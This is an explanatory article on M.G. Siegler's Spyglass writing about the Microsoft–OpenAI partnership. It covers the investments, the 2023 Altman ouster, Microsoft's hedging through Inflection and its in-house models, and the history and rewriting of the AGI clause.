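# M.G. Siegler on Microsoft and OpenAI

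## Who is M.G. Siegler, and what had Microsoft and OpenAI agreed?

M.G. Siegler is an American technology writer and investor who publishes Spyglass, a newsletter and website. Since March 2024 he has written there about the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. It supplied the computers OpenAI used to train its models, and it built those models into its own products. The two companies later fell out over money, ownership and control, and they rewrote their contract in October 2025 and again in April 2026. Siegler's index, Spyglass' *Microsoft & OpenAI*, lists about ninety related posts up to October 2025.

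Siegler comes from Ohio and worked as a web developer before he turned to journalism, covering start-ups for VentureBeat and then TechCrunch. In October 2011, he agreed to join his former TechCrunch boss, Mike Arrington, at CrunchFund, a new venture capital firm, as Primack (2011) reported in *Q&A with MG Siegler*. About a year and a half later, according to 9to5Google, he moved to Google's venture capital arm (now GV) as a general partner. GV's profile *M.G. Siegler* lists Slack and Stripe among the companies he backed. He stayed at GV until 2024, according to the encyclopedia article *M. G. Siegler*.

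By then he had started Spyglass. In his launch post, *In From the Cold*, he called himself "a writer who invests, rather than an investor who writes". A year later, in *One Year Undercover*, he counted 665 posts. The site combines a blog, a column and a newsletter, and full access costs $10 a month or $100 a year, according to its *About* page. Some of his key posts on Microsoft and OpenAI, including *The War of the AI Roses* from October 2024, are partly paywalled.

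Siegler's decade at Google is the part of his history most relevant to his writing on Microsoft and OpenAI. Google competes with Microsoft in cloud computing and search, and with OpenAI in AI models, so readers might fairly wonder whether he favors Google over its rivals. In *Nearly Afar* he wrote that his investing had left him with "a myriad of financial conflicts", and he admitted that he had disclosed them only sporadically. He gave no list, so readers cannot check whether any of them involves Microsoft or OpenAI. He also wrote that he is no longer a reporter and does not do company briefings, because he thinks talking regularly with companies distorts a writer's judgment.

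Siegler works from other people's reporting. He usually starts by quoting a story from The Information, the Wall Street Journal or the Financial Times, and then asks what each side wants. *OpenAI and Microsoft Risk Open War*, from June 2025, is typical. The Journal had reported that OpenAI's executives were discussing whether to accuse Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour. Siegler wrote that this "feels just like a threat", and he took it as a bargaining move to bring Microsoft back to the table. Over the next two days he added a report from The Information that OpenAI wanted Microsoft to hold 33% of the company after a planned restructuring, the number Siegler had guessed the previous October, and one from the Financial Times that Microsoft was prepared to walk away from the talks.

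He likes to keep score. When The Information reported in December 2025 that Amazon might invest $10 billion or more in OpenAI, he answered in *Conflicts & Interests in AI* by quoting his own prediction from a few weeks before. (The prediction had been "Google and/or Amazon", which is a fairly wide target.)

The weakness of this method is that Siegler's facts are only as good as the anonymous sources behind the original stories, some of whom were presumably negotiating through the press. Some of his inferences also rest on little evidence. In one issue of Spyglass, he found it noteworthy that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had thanked two friends for their help in a past crisis but not Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. The omission could be a sign of a rift, or it could mean nothing. But Siegler generally marks his guesses as guesses, so readers can hold him to his other claims.

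### Microsoft's early doubts

Altman, Elon Musk and others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. At first, it ran its experiments on Amazon's cloud. Much of what is known about Microsoft's side comes from Musk's lawsuit, which accuses OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission and Microsoft of helping. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 of the court documents in early 2026. It found that Microsoft persuaded OpenAI to switch to its cloud business, Azure, in 2016, largely for the prestige of having OpenAI as a customer.

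A year later OpenAI wanted far more. It hoped to train a system that could beat the best human players at the video game Dota 2, and Altman estimated that this would cost about $300 million at Azure's list prices, according to emails quoted by Windows Central. Jason Zander, who ran Azure, replied that Microsoft would need more than $500 million in extra revenue from the deal to justify it. He told Nadella that the cost made it a non-starter. OpenAI took the project to Google.

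By January 2018 the tone inside Microsoft had worsened. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the chips used to train AI. Harry Shum, the head of AI research, had visited the lab and seen no immediate breakthrough towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people at most intellectual work. But Scott saw a risk that if Microsoft said no, OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and disparage Azure as it left.

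Siegler (2026) discussed these emails in his newsletter on 11 May 2026, while the case was at trial. He wrote that almost all of Microsoft's executive team had seemed sceptical of OpenAI's prospects, and had cared more about good publicity and keeping the lab from Amazon than about where AI was going. He called this "cynical business dealings", but acknowledged that the future of AI was hard to see at the time. Sherwood News interpreted the emails in much the same way in *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026).

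This seems right for early 2018, except that fear of Amazon alone did not get Microsoft to pay. Right after the line about Amazon, Scott wrote that he was not sure keeping OpenAI friendly was worth what it was asking.

Fear of Google was a stronger motive for Microsoft. In June 2019 Scott told Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" after studying how far Microsoft trailed Google in training models. That month he and Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, asked Microsoft's board to approve a $1 billion investment in OpenAI. According to GeekWire's report from the trial, they argued in their memo that Microsoft lacked the experience and talent to build its own programme quickly, and that Azure needed a demanding customer to show it what to build next. Gates still wanted Microsoft to do the work itself. Nadella testified that he and Scott had come to think OpenAI's research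 on large language models was more promising than the alternatives.

That is a bet on a fairly specific technical direction. Siegler's charge of cynicism therefore fits the executives of 2018 better than the investors of 2019, and he himself dated the attitude to about eighteen months before the first big investment. The emails come from legal exhibits, many of which Musk's lawyers chose to support his case.

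### The terms as they stood in late 2023

Microsoft was investing in a company with an unusual structure. OpenAI needed more computing than donations could buy, and Musk, once its main backer, had stopped donating, so in 2019 it set up a "capped profit" business beneath the nonprofit. Investors could earn a return up to a ceiling, while the nonprofit's board kept control. The arrangement was meant to put OpenAI's mission, safe AGI that benefits everyone, ahead of its investors. The operating agreement, which Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain* quoted in November 2023, warned investors that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to do so.

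Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, had suspected from the start that OpenAI's nonprofit status was mainly a way to attract idealistic researchers. In July 2019 Hood told colleagues that the ceiling on returns was larger than 90% of public companies, and she thought it probably wasn't "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She thought that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would profit mainly by selling it computing.

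Microsoft committed about $13 billion to OpenAI: $1 billion in 2019, up to $2 billion in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. It provided the money in stages. *Microsoft starts talking about OpenAI, but disclosures still fall far short* (Usvyatsky and McKenna, 2025) quotes a filing in which Microsoft said it had funded $11.6 billion by September 2025. A large part of the investment was computing credits rather than cash, as Siegler noted in *Will OpenAI Bite the Microsoft Hand That Feeds?* (May 2024), his first long post on the friction between the companies. OpenAI spent those credits on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, so much of the investment stayed within Microsoft.

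In return, Microsoft became OpenAI's only supplier of computing. Developers building on OpenAI's models through a programming interface (API) also had to reach them on Azure. Microsoft held a licence to OpenAI's technology, including the source code and trained models, and used them across Windows, Office and its other software. The licence did not cover AGI, so Microsoft would lose access to the newest technology if OpenAI declared that it had built AGI.

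The contract also divided the money OpenAI made in two ways that are easy to confuse. Under the revenue share, OpenAI paid Microsoft a percentage of its sales, whether or not OpenAI was profitable. Press reports put the figure at 20%. Microsoft's filings, as Usvyatsky and McKenna quote them, mention "reciprocal revenue-sharing arrangements" without giving a percentage.

The profit rights were a claim on future earnings, which investors held in place of ordinary shares. By Siegler's account, Microsoft would take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its investment, and roughly 49% after that. On $13 billion, OpenAI would have had to earn a little over $17 billion in profit before Microsoft's portion fell. OpenAI was losing money, so the rights had not yet produced any cash, but they lowered the value of later investors' stakes. Holmes, Drew and Koehn reported in *Why Microsoft Will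 Likely Keep Its Iron Grip on OpenAI’s Future Profits* that some of these investors hoped Microsoft would give up part of its claim, though the reporters did not expect it to.

Microsoft had no seat or vote on OpenAI's board, but it could veto major decisions, such as a merger or a change of corporate structure. These needed the consent of investors who had put in most of the capital, and in 2019 Microsoft accounted for 85% of it. Musk's lawyers argued at trial that this amounted to control. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who handles such deals, testified that Microsoft had never refused a request. Even so, OpenAI could not become a more conventional company unless Microsoft agreed.

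### The November 2023 ouster

None of these rights covered the choice of chief executive. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Mira Murati, the technology chief and the board's pick to replace him temporarily, called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before Altman learned of his dismissal. Scott told colleagues that weekend that Ilya Sutskever, a board member and OpenAI's chief scientist, had been increasingly at odds with Altman, according to an email published by Internal Tech Emails (2026).

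By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had the papers ready for a new subsidiary that could take in Altman and his staff. The company estimated the cost at roughly $25 billion. On Sunday night Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire them. He later testified that this was not his preference, but that the worst outcome would have been for them all to go to a competitor. Meanwhile, many of OpenAI's employees were threatening to resign.

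On Tuesday, as Altman negotiated his return, he sent Nadella and Scott the names of possible new directors. They turned some down, including one who got a "strong strong no" from Scott. That night, OpenAI announced that Altman was back, with a new board. Siegler calls the episode "The Blip".

Thompson had written on the Monday that one could argue Microsoft had just acquired OpenAI for nothing. That deal fell through a day later. He also conceded that he had underrated how unstable a partner OpenAI's structure made it, and that conclusion held up better. Siegler drew a similar lesson in his May 2024 post. He wrote that Microsoft had helped to put Altman back, but that the crisis had also exposed the risk of investing in what was still a nonprofit, and that Microsoft seemed to have been hedging its bet ever since.

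### Main events, 2019–2026

- **July 2019:** Microsoft announces its first $1 billion investment and becomes OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier.
- **March 2021:** Microsoft commits up to $2 billion more, and does not disclose it until January 2023.
- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **January 2023:** Microsoft commits a further $10 billion.
- **17–21 November 2023:** OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, then takes him back.
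- **March 2024:** Microsoft hires most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up; Siegler begins to write about friction with OpenAI.
- **27 December 2024:** OpenAI announces that it will give up its capped-profit structure.
- **January 2025:** OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and others announce Stargate, a data-centre project.
- **June 2025:** The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI has considered accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour.
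- **11 September 2025:** The two companies sign a preliminary agreement on a new structure.
- **28 October 2025:** OpenAI's business becomes a public benefit corporation, and Microsoft holds about 27% of it.
- **3 November 2025:** OpenAI signs a $38 billion computing contract with Amazon.
- **Early 2026:** Amazon agrees to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, according to GeekWire.
- **March 2026:** Microsoft threatens to sue over who may sell access to OpenAI's models, according to Semafor's *Microsoft’s options to rein in OpenAI* (2026).
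- **April 2026:** A new agreement lets OpenAI sell its products on any cloud and removes the AGI clause.
- **May 2026:** Microsoft executives testify in Musk's lawsuit.

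## Why does Siegler think Microsoft pulled away from OpenAI?

Siegler has explained Microsoft's retreat in two main ways. In 2024 he thought Microsoft was building a fallback because Sam Altman's ouster had shown that a company it relied on could fall apart in a weekend. From February 2025 he put more weight on money, arguing that OpenAI wanted far more data centres than Microsoft was willing to pay for. The two explanations are compatible, and Siegler often combines them, but they lead to different verdicts on whether Microsoft was right to pull back.

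### A hedge against another crisis

The $25 billion that Microsoft expected to spend on hiring OpenAI's staff during the ouster also appears in text messages from Musk's lawsuit. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told Altman and Nadella that paying employees for their stakes would cost that much, or $29 billion including Sutskever's. In *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI*, Siegler guessed that the total would have been $30–35 billion, because Microsoft would probably have paid OpenAI's other investors something to avoid lawsuits.

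That estimate may well be too low. Siegler valued the whole company at $29 billion at the time, based on private sales of its stakes. But if the employees' portion alone was worth that much, all of OpenAI, including Microsoft's large claim on its profits, must have been worth a good deal more. The other investors would have wanted more too.

In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the 70 staff of Inflection AI, the start-up behind a chatbot called Pi, including two of its three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Siegler argues in *What Was the Point of Inflection?* that Microsoft did not buy the company because regulators would have objected, so it reused "the old playbook they nearly ran with OpenAI". He calls this kind of deal a "hackquisition", in which a large company hires a start-up's leaders and staff and licenses its technology but leaves the company standing. Google and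 Meta later made similar deals. Siegler infers the link between the OpenAI plan and the Inflection deal from the timing and the method, but the inference is reasonable.

Microsoft agreed to pay Inflection about $650 million. Roughly $620 million was for a licence to Inflection's models, and $30 million was for Inflection to waive any legal claims over the mass hiring. Siegler took these figures from The Information, and SCMP's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff* gave the same breakdown. He thought Microsoft had little use for the models and was disguising an acquisition by overpaying for the licence. His title, *This is Expensive Coffee*, comes from a film in which a suspiciously high price for coffee reveals a hidden payment.

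He also hinted that the price might reflect the value of Inflection's chips. Suleyman had once said that the company had around 22,000 H100s, Nvidia's most sought-after AI chip at the time. At about $30,000 each, they would be worth $660 million. "What a strange coincidence! Or not," Siegler wrote.

It is probably a coincidence. Inflection had promised its investors 1.5 times their money on a first round of $225 million and 1.1 times on a second round of $1.3 billion, a total of about $1.77 billion. The Information thought that Inflection had not spent much of what it had raised. If it had $1.1 billion left, a fee of $650 million would have covered the rest, which would explain the fee without the chips.

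Other people saw a hedge too. Fortune (2024) pointed to Microsoft's $16 million investment in Mistral, a French rival of OpenAI, and to a report that Microsoft was developing cheaper AI of its own. That August, an unnamed Microsoft sales executive told the Financial Times that the company's other partnerships were a safeguard in case OpenAI went down or a new start-up made something better. Siegler quoted this in *Microsoft's Hedge Against OpenAI*. The worry about a better start-up is ordinary business sense, though, and would have applied without any ouster. Eric Boyd, who managed the relationship with OpenAI for Azure, told the same newspaper that he had seen no particular change of strategy after the crisis. (He began with "At least to me", which Siegler enjoyed.)

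Siegler thought the Inflection deal was a bad hedge. He called it "a total mess" when it happened. Two months later he wrote in Spyglass that most people one talked to considered it a "huge mistake", because it had annoyed Altman and because it was a bet on Suleyman, "a divisive figure" with "questionable bonafides". He didn't name these people or explain what was wrong with Suleyman's credentials. He also twice called Suleyman a co-founder of OpenAI, in his first post on Inflection and in a footnote to the one on the OpenAI plan. Suleyman actually co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI lab, and then Inflection, as stated in the title of Nadella's announcement, *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot* (2024). These look like slips, since Siegler gets it right elsewhere.

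By October 2024 Siegler thought the hedge was starting to work. Six months later, in *Hey Jealousy*, he wrote of its "failure". Microsoft had hired Suleyman to build AI products for the general public, but its assistant, Copilot, had not caught on while ChatGPT kept growing. That is a fair criticism of Copilot, but a hedge against OpenAI's collapse needs good models, and Copilot's popularity is a poor measure of their quality.

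### Microsoft's own models

Suleyman's team released its first in-house models in August 2025, almost a year and a half after he arrived. The team trained one of them, MAI-1-preview, on 15,000 H100s. Suleyman called this "a tiny cluster in the grand scheme of things", and it was smaller than the cluster he had boasted of at Inflection.

Until then, Microsoft had said it was building smaller models because it was leaving the most advanced ones, known as frontier models, to OpenAI. Siegler didn't believe this. In *OpenAI & Microsoft Agree to Agree, Tentatively*, from September 2025, he wrote that the AGI clause threatened Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology and also stopped Microsoft from pursuing AGI itself. He guessed that the companies' next contract would lift this bar, and in October it did. In *OpenAI Gets Their Cake and Microsoft Gets Their Stake*, he wrote that Microsoft's AI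 team had spent months acting as if it were happy with the smaller work, when really "they just weren't allowed" to aim for AGI.

He was right that the bar existed. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* that the contract also limited how much computation could go into any one Microsoft model. Suleyman told them this was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size. Business Insider reported, in a story excerpted by Briefly, that the bar ran through 2030 and was a big reason for Microsoft's narrower strategy.

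Calling the contract "a big reason" for Microsoft's slow start is a weaker claim than Siegler's, and probably a better one. A lack of chips seems to have held Suleyman's team back too. When he talked to staff about MAI-1-preview in September 2025, he emphasized the size of the cluster and his plans to use ones six to ten times larger. Once the contract had changed, it also suited him to blame the old one for the slow start.

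Nine days after the October deal, Suleyman announced a new team to work on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance, with Simonyan as its chief scientist. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) promised systems that would stay within limits and under human control. In March 2026 Nadella handed Copilot to another executive, Jacob Andreou, so that Suleyman could concentrate on models. Nadella and Suleyman explained the change to employees in *Announcing Copilot leadership update* (2026), and both gave lower running costs as one of the reasons for building models in-house. The hedge was therefore also meant to save money, which brings Siegler's two explanations closer together.

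By August 2026, Ali Farhadi was leading the superintelligence team. He told Foley that its long-term mission was self-sufficiency (*Microsoft 2.5*, 2026). Suleyman was still chief executive of Microsoft AI that December, when he spoke at the conference Lichtenberg covered (*No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*, 2026).

The clearest product of this work so far is MAI-Base-2, a base model that Microsoft announced in October 2026. A base model has learned from a huge body of data but has not had the further training that turns it into a finished product. Microsoft trained MAI-Base-2 for 38 days on 16,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*. Suleyman told staff that it beat the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and took a quarter of the computing power to train, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一*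 (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider story.

In November he was more modest in public. He said MAI-Base-2 had scored 0.819 on an OpenAI test of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where lower is better. He described that as "in the same ballpark" as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Faisal (2026) noted in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* that OpenAI's newest models were already below 0.8. Microsoft also released a batch of finished models that month, under the headline *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026).

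Then, on 7 December, Suleyman said that Microsoft deliberately keeps its models two to three months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *微软放弃AI模型竞速微软自研模型故意落后两三月* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal Sina. This complicates Siegler's charge that Microsoft disguised a contractual bar as a choice, because the bar has gone and Microsoft still describes its lag as a choice. Perhaps it was partly a choice all along, or perhaps Microsoft will call any lag a choice. Some suspicion seems fair, since Microsoft did so in 2025, when its contract gave it no alternative.

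### The cost of supplying OpenAI

Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's only supplier of computing in January 2025. That month OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan with the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software and cloud company Oracle and others to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. Microsoft joined as a technology partner but invested no money. In a separate statement, it said OpenAI could now use other suppliers.

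Siegler made the financial case for this a month later, in *Microsoft Outsources OpenAI's Ambitions to SoftBank*. Microsoft planned capital spending of about $80 billion in the year to June 2025, mostly on data centres and chips. Stargate's backers seemed able to raise the first $100 billion. If Microsoft had paid that as well, he reasoned, its spending for the year would have risen to $180 billion. The full $500 billion, spread evenly over four years, would have added $125 billion a year, for an annual total of $205 billion.

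Nadella had told CNBC that he was "good for my $80B". Siegler took this as a message to Wall Street that Microsoft would stick to its spending plan and had found someone else to cover the additional spending OpenAI wanted. Many people took it as a dig at Stargate and its implausibly large budget.

Siegler's sums are rough. He called the $500 billion "a made up big round number", and he added Stargate to Microsoft's whole existing budget, even though some of that $80 billion was already going on computing for OpenAI. OpenAI also pays for the computing it uses, so Microsoft would have got some of the money back, though part of that would have been money it had invested in OpenAI. But the argument holds even if the estimate is far too high. An extra $50 billion a year, instead of $100 billion, would still have raised Microsoft's spending by more than 60%.

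OpenAI expected to spend $320 billion between 2025 and 2030, up from an earlier estimate of $200 billion, and more than half of that was for training models. Siegler guessed that Microsoft wanted to get out of the training part. Computing that serves customers earns money as they use it, whereas a training run earns money only if the finished model sells. His guess is plausible because Nadella had recently argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that spending on AI should keep pace with real business growth.

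The next day Bloomberg, citing research from the brokerage TD Cowen, reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases on "a couple of hundred megawatts" of data-centre capacity in the United States. This seemed to test the theory, because it raised the possibility that Microsoft was building more than it would need. In *AI Data Center Demand Isn't Collapsing, It's Shifting*, Siegler disagreed. He thought Microsoft had reserved the space in case it had to supply all of OpenAI's growth, and could now let it go because SoftBank and Oracle were stepping in.

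A second TD Cowen note supported Siegler's theory. It attributed the pullback to OpenAI's move towards other partners and described the overall effect on demand for rented data centres as "net neutral". Microsoft repeated that it would spend more than $80 billion that year. Siegler admitted that he might be biased, since he had published the theory only a day before.

Later deals mostly support Siegler's view of demand. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI signed a $38 billion computing contract with Amazon and agreed to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure. Microsoft had a new GB200 cluster running for its own models by November. The cancelled leases were clearly not the start of a collapse. But the Azure contract also shows that Microsoft was still happy to sell OpenAI computing on an enormous scale, so the cost argument better explains why it gave up being the sole supplier than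 why it might want to stop supplying OpenAI. Microsoft's $80 billion promise covered a single financial year and was not a lasting ceiling, so Siegler stretched it when he later wrote that Nadella was good for that much "but not a penny more".

A less flattering explanation is that Microsoft gave up exclusivity because it couldn't build fast enough. Zeus Kerravala, a technology analyst, told Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, that exclusivity was something Microsoft "was struggling to meet anyway".

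The cancelled leases are compatible with a shortage, because leases are for future capacity. Microsoft could have been short of computing in 2025 and still have doubted that it would want so much a few years later. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Altman and Nadella were at odds over the computing Microsoft provided, which would fit either a shortage or reluctance. Kerravala offered no figures, so it's hard to say how much of the retreat was forced by a shortage.

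### Was it a mistake?

Siegler's view of Microsoft's retreat has varied over time. In February 2025 he wrote that "it's hard to blame them", because Nadella had a public company to run and investors would eventually turn against heavy spending on AI.

He was less sure in September, when Nvidia announced plans to invest $100 billion in OpenAI. The first $10 billion would buy about 2% of the company, and nine more payments of the same size would follow as new data centres opened. OpenAI told Microsoft about the deal only a day before signing. In *OpenAI Sells Its Stake to Win AI*, Siegler suggested that Microsoft might come to regret letting the relationship get so bad. In his view, Microsoft would now, oddly, be a bit relieved if OpenAI failed, because that would prove it was right to step back. If OpenAI succeeded, it could become bigger than Microsoft.

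By October, he was writing that Microsoft's efforts to distance itself had been "always especially wild to me". That "always" is hard to reconcile with what he wrote in February.

Siegler based his February verdict on the yearly cost of building for OpenAI, and his October verdict on the return on Microsoft's investment, which had turned about $13 billion into a stake worth roughly $135 billion. But Microsoft earned much of that return while it was pulling back. It kept its stake and its licence, and let other companies pay for a good part of the growth that made the stake valuable. The size of the gain is therefore weak evidence that Microsoft should have stayed closer. Lost business, such as the Amazon contract, would be better evidence, though Microsoft might not have had the capacity to take that contract on.

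After the October deal, Siegler returned to the question in *Why Microsoft Pushed OpenAI Aside*. He wrote that there had to be a strategy "beyond simply fear or spite" and looked for it in Nadella's podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel and the chip analyst Dylan Patel. Siegler conceded that Nadella never answered the question directly, but concluded that Microsoft felt the need "to fully control their own AI destiny". This explanation is broader than hedging or budget concerns, and it matches what Suleyman and Farhadi have said about self-sufficiency. By April 2026, in *Microsoft Claws Away 'The Clause' as OpenAI Claws Back Some Independence*, he expected Microsoft to welcome even more distance.

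Siegler's strongest argument for staying close to OpenAI was that Microsoft could never have built this kind of AI on its own. In October 2025 he wrote that even Google, which employed the inventors of the underlying technology, had made a poor start, and that Microsoft "wouldn't have even gotten that far". A year later Microsoft had a base model that came close to one of OpenAI's. But it had held a licence to OpenAI's technology throughout, and Suleyman's boast to staff about MAI-Base-2 relied on confidential information about OpenAI's models.

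## What did the AGI clause do, and why did it matter?

Siegler and others call the term that kept AGI out of Microsoft's licence "The Clause". OpenAI never invoked it, but the two companies argued over it for years before dropping it in April 2026.

### How the clause worked

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit had the power to declare AGI. Siegler wrote that the board was supposed to consult Microsoft. OpenAI said on its website that AGI would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", as quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*.

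A declaration of AGI would have shut Microsoft out of the new system, but Microsoft would apparently have kept the earlier technology. In April 2025 Siegler described the arrangement as a way for OpenAI to break off and work only on AGI while Microsoft kept the earlier work. By September he was less sure that Microsoft would keep the earlier work. OpenAI stated on its website that the licences applied to "pre-AGI technology", which supports his first account. But older models would have been poor compensation if OpenAI had something much better.

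The purpose of the clause goes back to OpenAI's need for money in 2019. Building a product would have paid for computing, but OpenAI (2019) said this "would mean changing our focus", so it would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chairman, told Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, that the licences were meant to fund the work on AGI and that OpenAI would refuse any that went against its mission. When Musk backed the lab, one of his worries was that a single company might own AGI. According to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, OpenAI did not intend AGI to generate any financial return.

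*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the financial columnist Matt Levine, who imagined in 2023 how this might end. In Levine's scenario, OpenAI pays its investors their capped return and says "bye". Its superintelligence then solves humanity's problems, and nobody needs Microsoft products. Levine was joking, but the contract was meant for roughly that situation.

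### What counted as AGI?

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's 2019 statement on the Microsoft deal described AGI as a system that could master more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert, "like a tool which combines the skills of Curie, Turing, and Bach". This was a higher bar, since a system could do most paid work without that range of expertise. Even the charter's definition would be hard to apply in a contract dispute, because "most" work could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages.

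In December 2024 The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement between the companies, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which totaled roughly $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, this test was in addition to the one about outperforming humans. OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

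The profit test gave Microsoft a lot of protection, because it would lose access only to technology that could earn enough to pay early investors everything they were due. The test also undercut the clause's original purpose, because an AI that outperformed people at most work but couldn't earn $100 billion would have stayed in Microsoft's licence. Still, the word "ability" left room for OpenAI's board to argue that a new model could earn $100 billion long before it had done so. That may be why the clause still worried Microsoft in 2025.

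Siegler saw early that the definition of AGI would cause trouble. Spyglass lists a March 2024 post on Musk's lawsuit titled *It Depends What the Meaning of the Acronym 'AGI' Is*. That May he wrote there that nobody had an actual definition of AGI and that he was "just not sure how realistic of a goal it is anymore". He expected OpenAI to keep talking about AGI while turning to "regular old non-AGI product development".

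Siegler was right about the products. Data Center Dynamics quoted Altman as saying that at the start "we had no idea we were going to be a product company". But OpenAI did not give up on AGI, and Siegler's doubts seem to have faded. In October 2025 he wrote that the company would need hundreds of billions of dollars, if not trillions, to get to "AGI (or bust)".

The success of ChatGPT also made the clause more valuable to OpenAI, by giving the company an ordinary commercial reason to want Microsoft's access to end. If AGI was the only goal, OpenAI could happily let Microsoft sell whatever OpenAI made along the way, but those products had now become a huge business.

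### The clause as a bargaining chip

Siegler's main view is that the clause gave OpenAI "a position of power over Microsoft", as he put it in 2026. The best evidence is that OpenAI considered both giving the clause up and using it. Reuters' *OpenAI aims more investment by removing 'AGI' clause with Microsoft* (2024), citing the Financial Times, reported that in December 2024 OpenAI was discussing whether to remove the clause to attract more investment. Four months later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI officials had raised the possibility of triggering it. If OpenAI had still seen the clause mainly as a safeguard for humanity, it would presumably have been slower to treat it as negotiable.

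In *Hey Jealousy*, Siegler wondered what the threat was for but didn't settle on an answer. OpenAI might have wanted to stop Microsoft from copying its work or distilling it, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It might have been worried about safety, or it might have wanted to remind Microsoft that each company could ruin the other.

Deterrence seems the best explanation. Microsoft could block OpenAI's restructuring, and OpenAI stood to lose tens of billions of dollars if it didn't restructure by the end of 2025. Threatening to cut off Microsoft's access was an obvious response. Concern about copying is also plausible, since Suleyman's team was building rival models by then. The passages Siegler quoted from the Journal's report don't suggest that safety was the reason.

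The threat would not have been easy to carry out, though. Microsoft's negotiators told OpenAI that its technology was nowhere near the threshold, and Nadella had dismissed the idea of declaring AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". OpenAI was losing money, so it would have had a weak case under the profit test. A declaration would probably have led to a lawsuit when OpenAI needed to reassure investors.

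Siegler thought Nadella's annoyance had changed OpenAI's vocabulary. In September 2025, he wrote that Altman's repeated hints that AGI was close were "clearly pissing off" Nadella, and so the talk "suddenly shifted to 'superintelligence'". The evidence for this is mostly timing. Siegler's post *The Endless Rebranding of AI*, published two months earlier, described how companies kept moving from one term to the next, so OpenAI may just have been following other companies. Microsoft also adopted "superintelligence" in November 2025, when it named Suleyman's new team.

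Siegler's clearest mistake about the clause was thinking, in April 2025, that the AGI question was "largely resolved". When OpenAI announced Stargate that January, Microsoft had described changes to the contract and given an end date of 2030. Siegler thought the date might now override any declaration of AGI. He had some reason to think so, because a source had told The Information that Microsoft would get access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030. He also acknowledged that the issue might never have been "fully resolved".

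During the talks that summer, Microsoft was reportedly demanding to keep its access to OpenAI's products even after AGI, according to Futurism's *Bad Breakup*. OpenAI thought this would break their agreement. In September the New York Times reported that the AGI clause would remain in the new contract in modified form.

### The October 2025 rewrite

Siegler expected the modified clause to end the bar on Microsoft pursuing AGI itself and to leave Microsoft "some form of access" to OpenAI's technology beyond 2030. He was right about both. The second was a fairly safe guess, because Microsoft had reportedly asked for later access and Siegler thought it had the stronger negotiating position.

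Under the new terms, published by OpenAI (2025), OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an "independent expert panel" would have to verify it. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and would include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to OpenAI's research, the confidential methods used to develop the models, would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. Microsoft would keep its rights to the models' architecture and weights (the learned numbers that make a model work), so it could still run OpenAI's models but would lose access to the methods for making new ones.

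Fortune (2025) wrote that Microsoft appeared to have won significant concessions, and Siegler called the rights beyond AGI "a big win". He also wrote that these rights negated the clause, which overstates their effect. "Research" included models that OpenAI intended only for internal use, so if OpenAI had built AGI, had it verified and kept it internal, Microsoft would apparently have had no right to it. Verified AGI would also have ended the revenue share, and Microsoft's exclusive rights lasted only until AGI. In April 2026 Siegler wrote that Microsoft had "defanged" the clause, which is more accurate.

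Microsoft's new freedom to pursue AGI was also limited. If it used OpenAI's technology to reach AGI before OpenAI declared it, its models would be subject to computing thresholds. The companies set these well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models, but Siegler thought the limit could still become "a massive issue" if Microsoft ever got that far.

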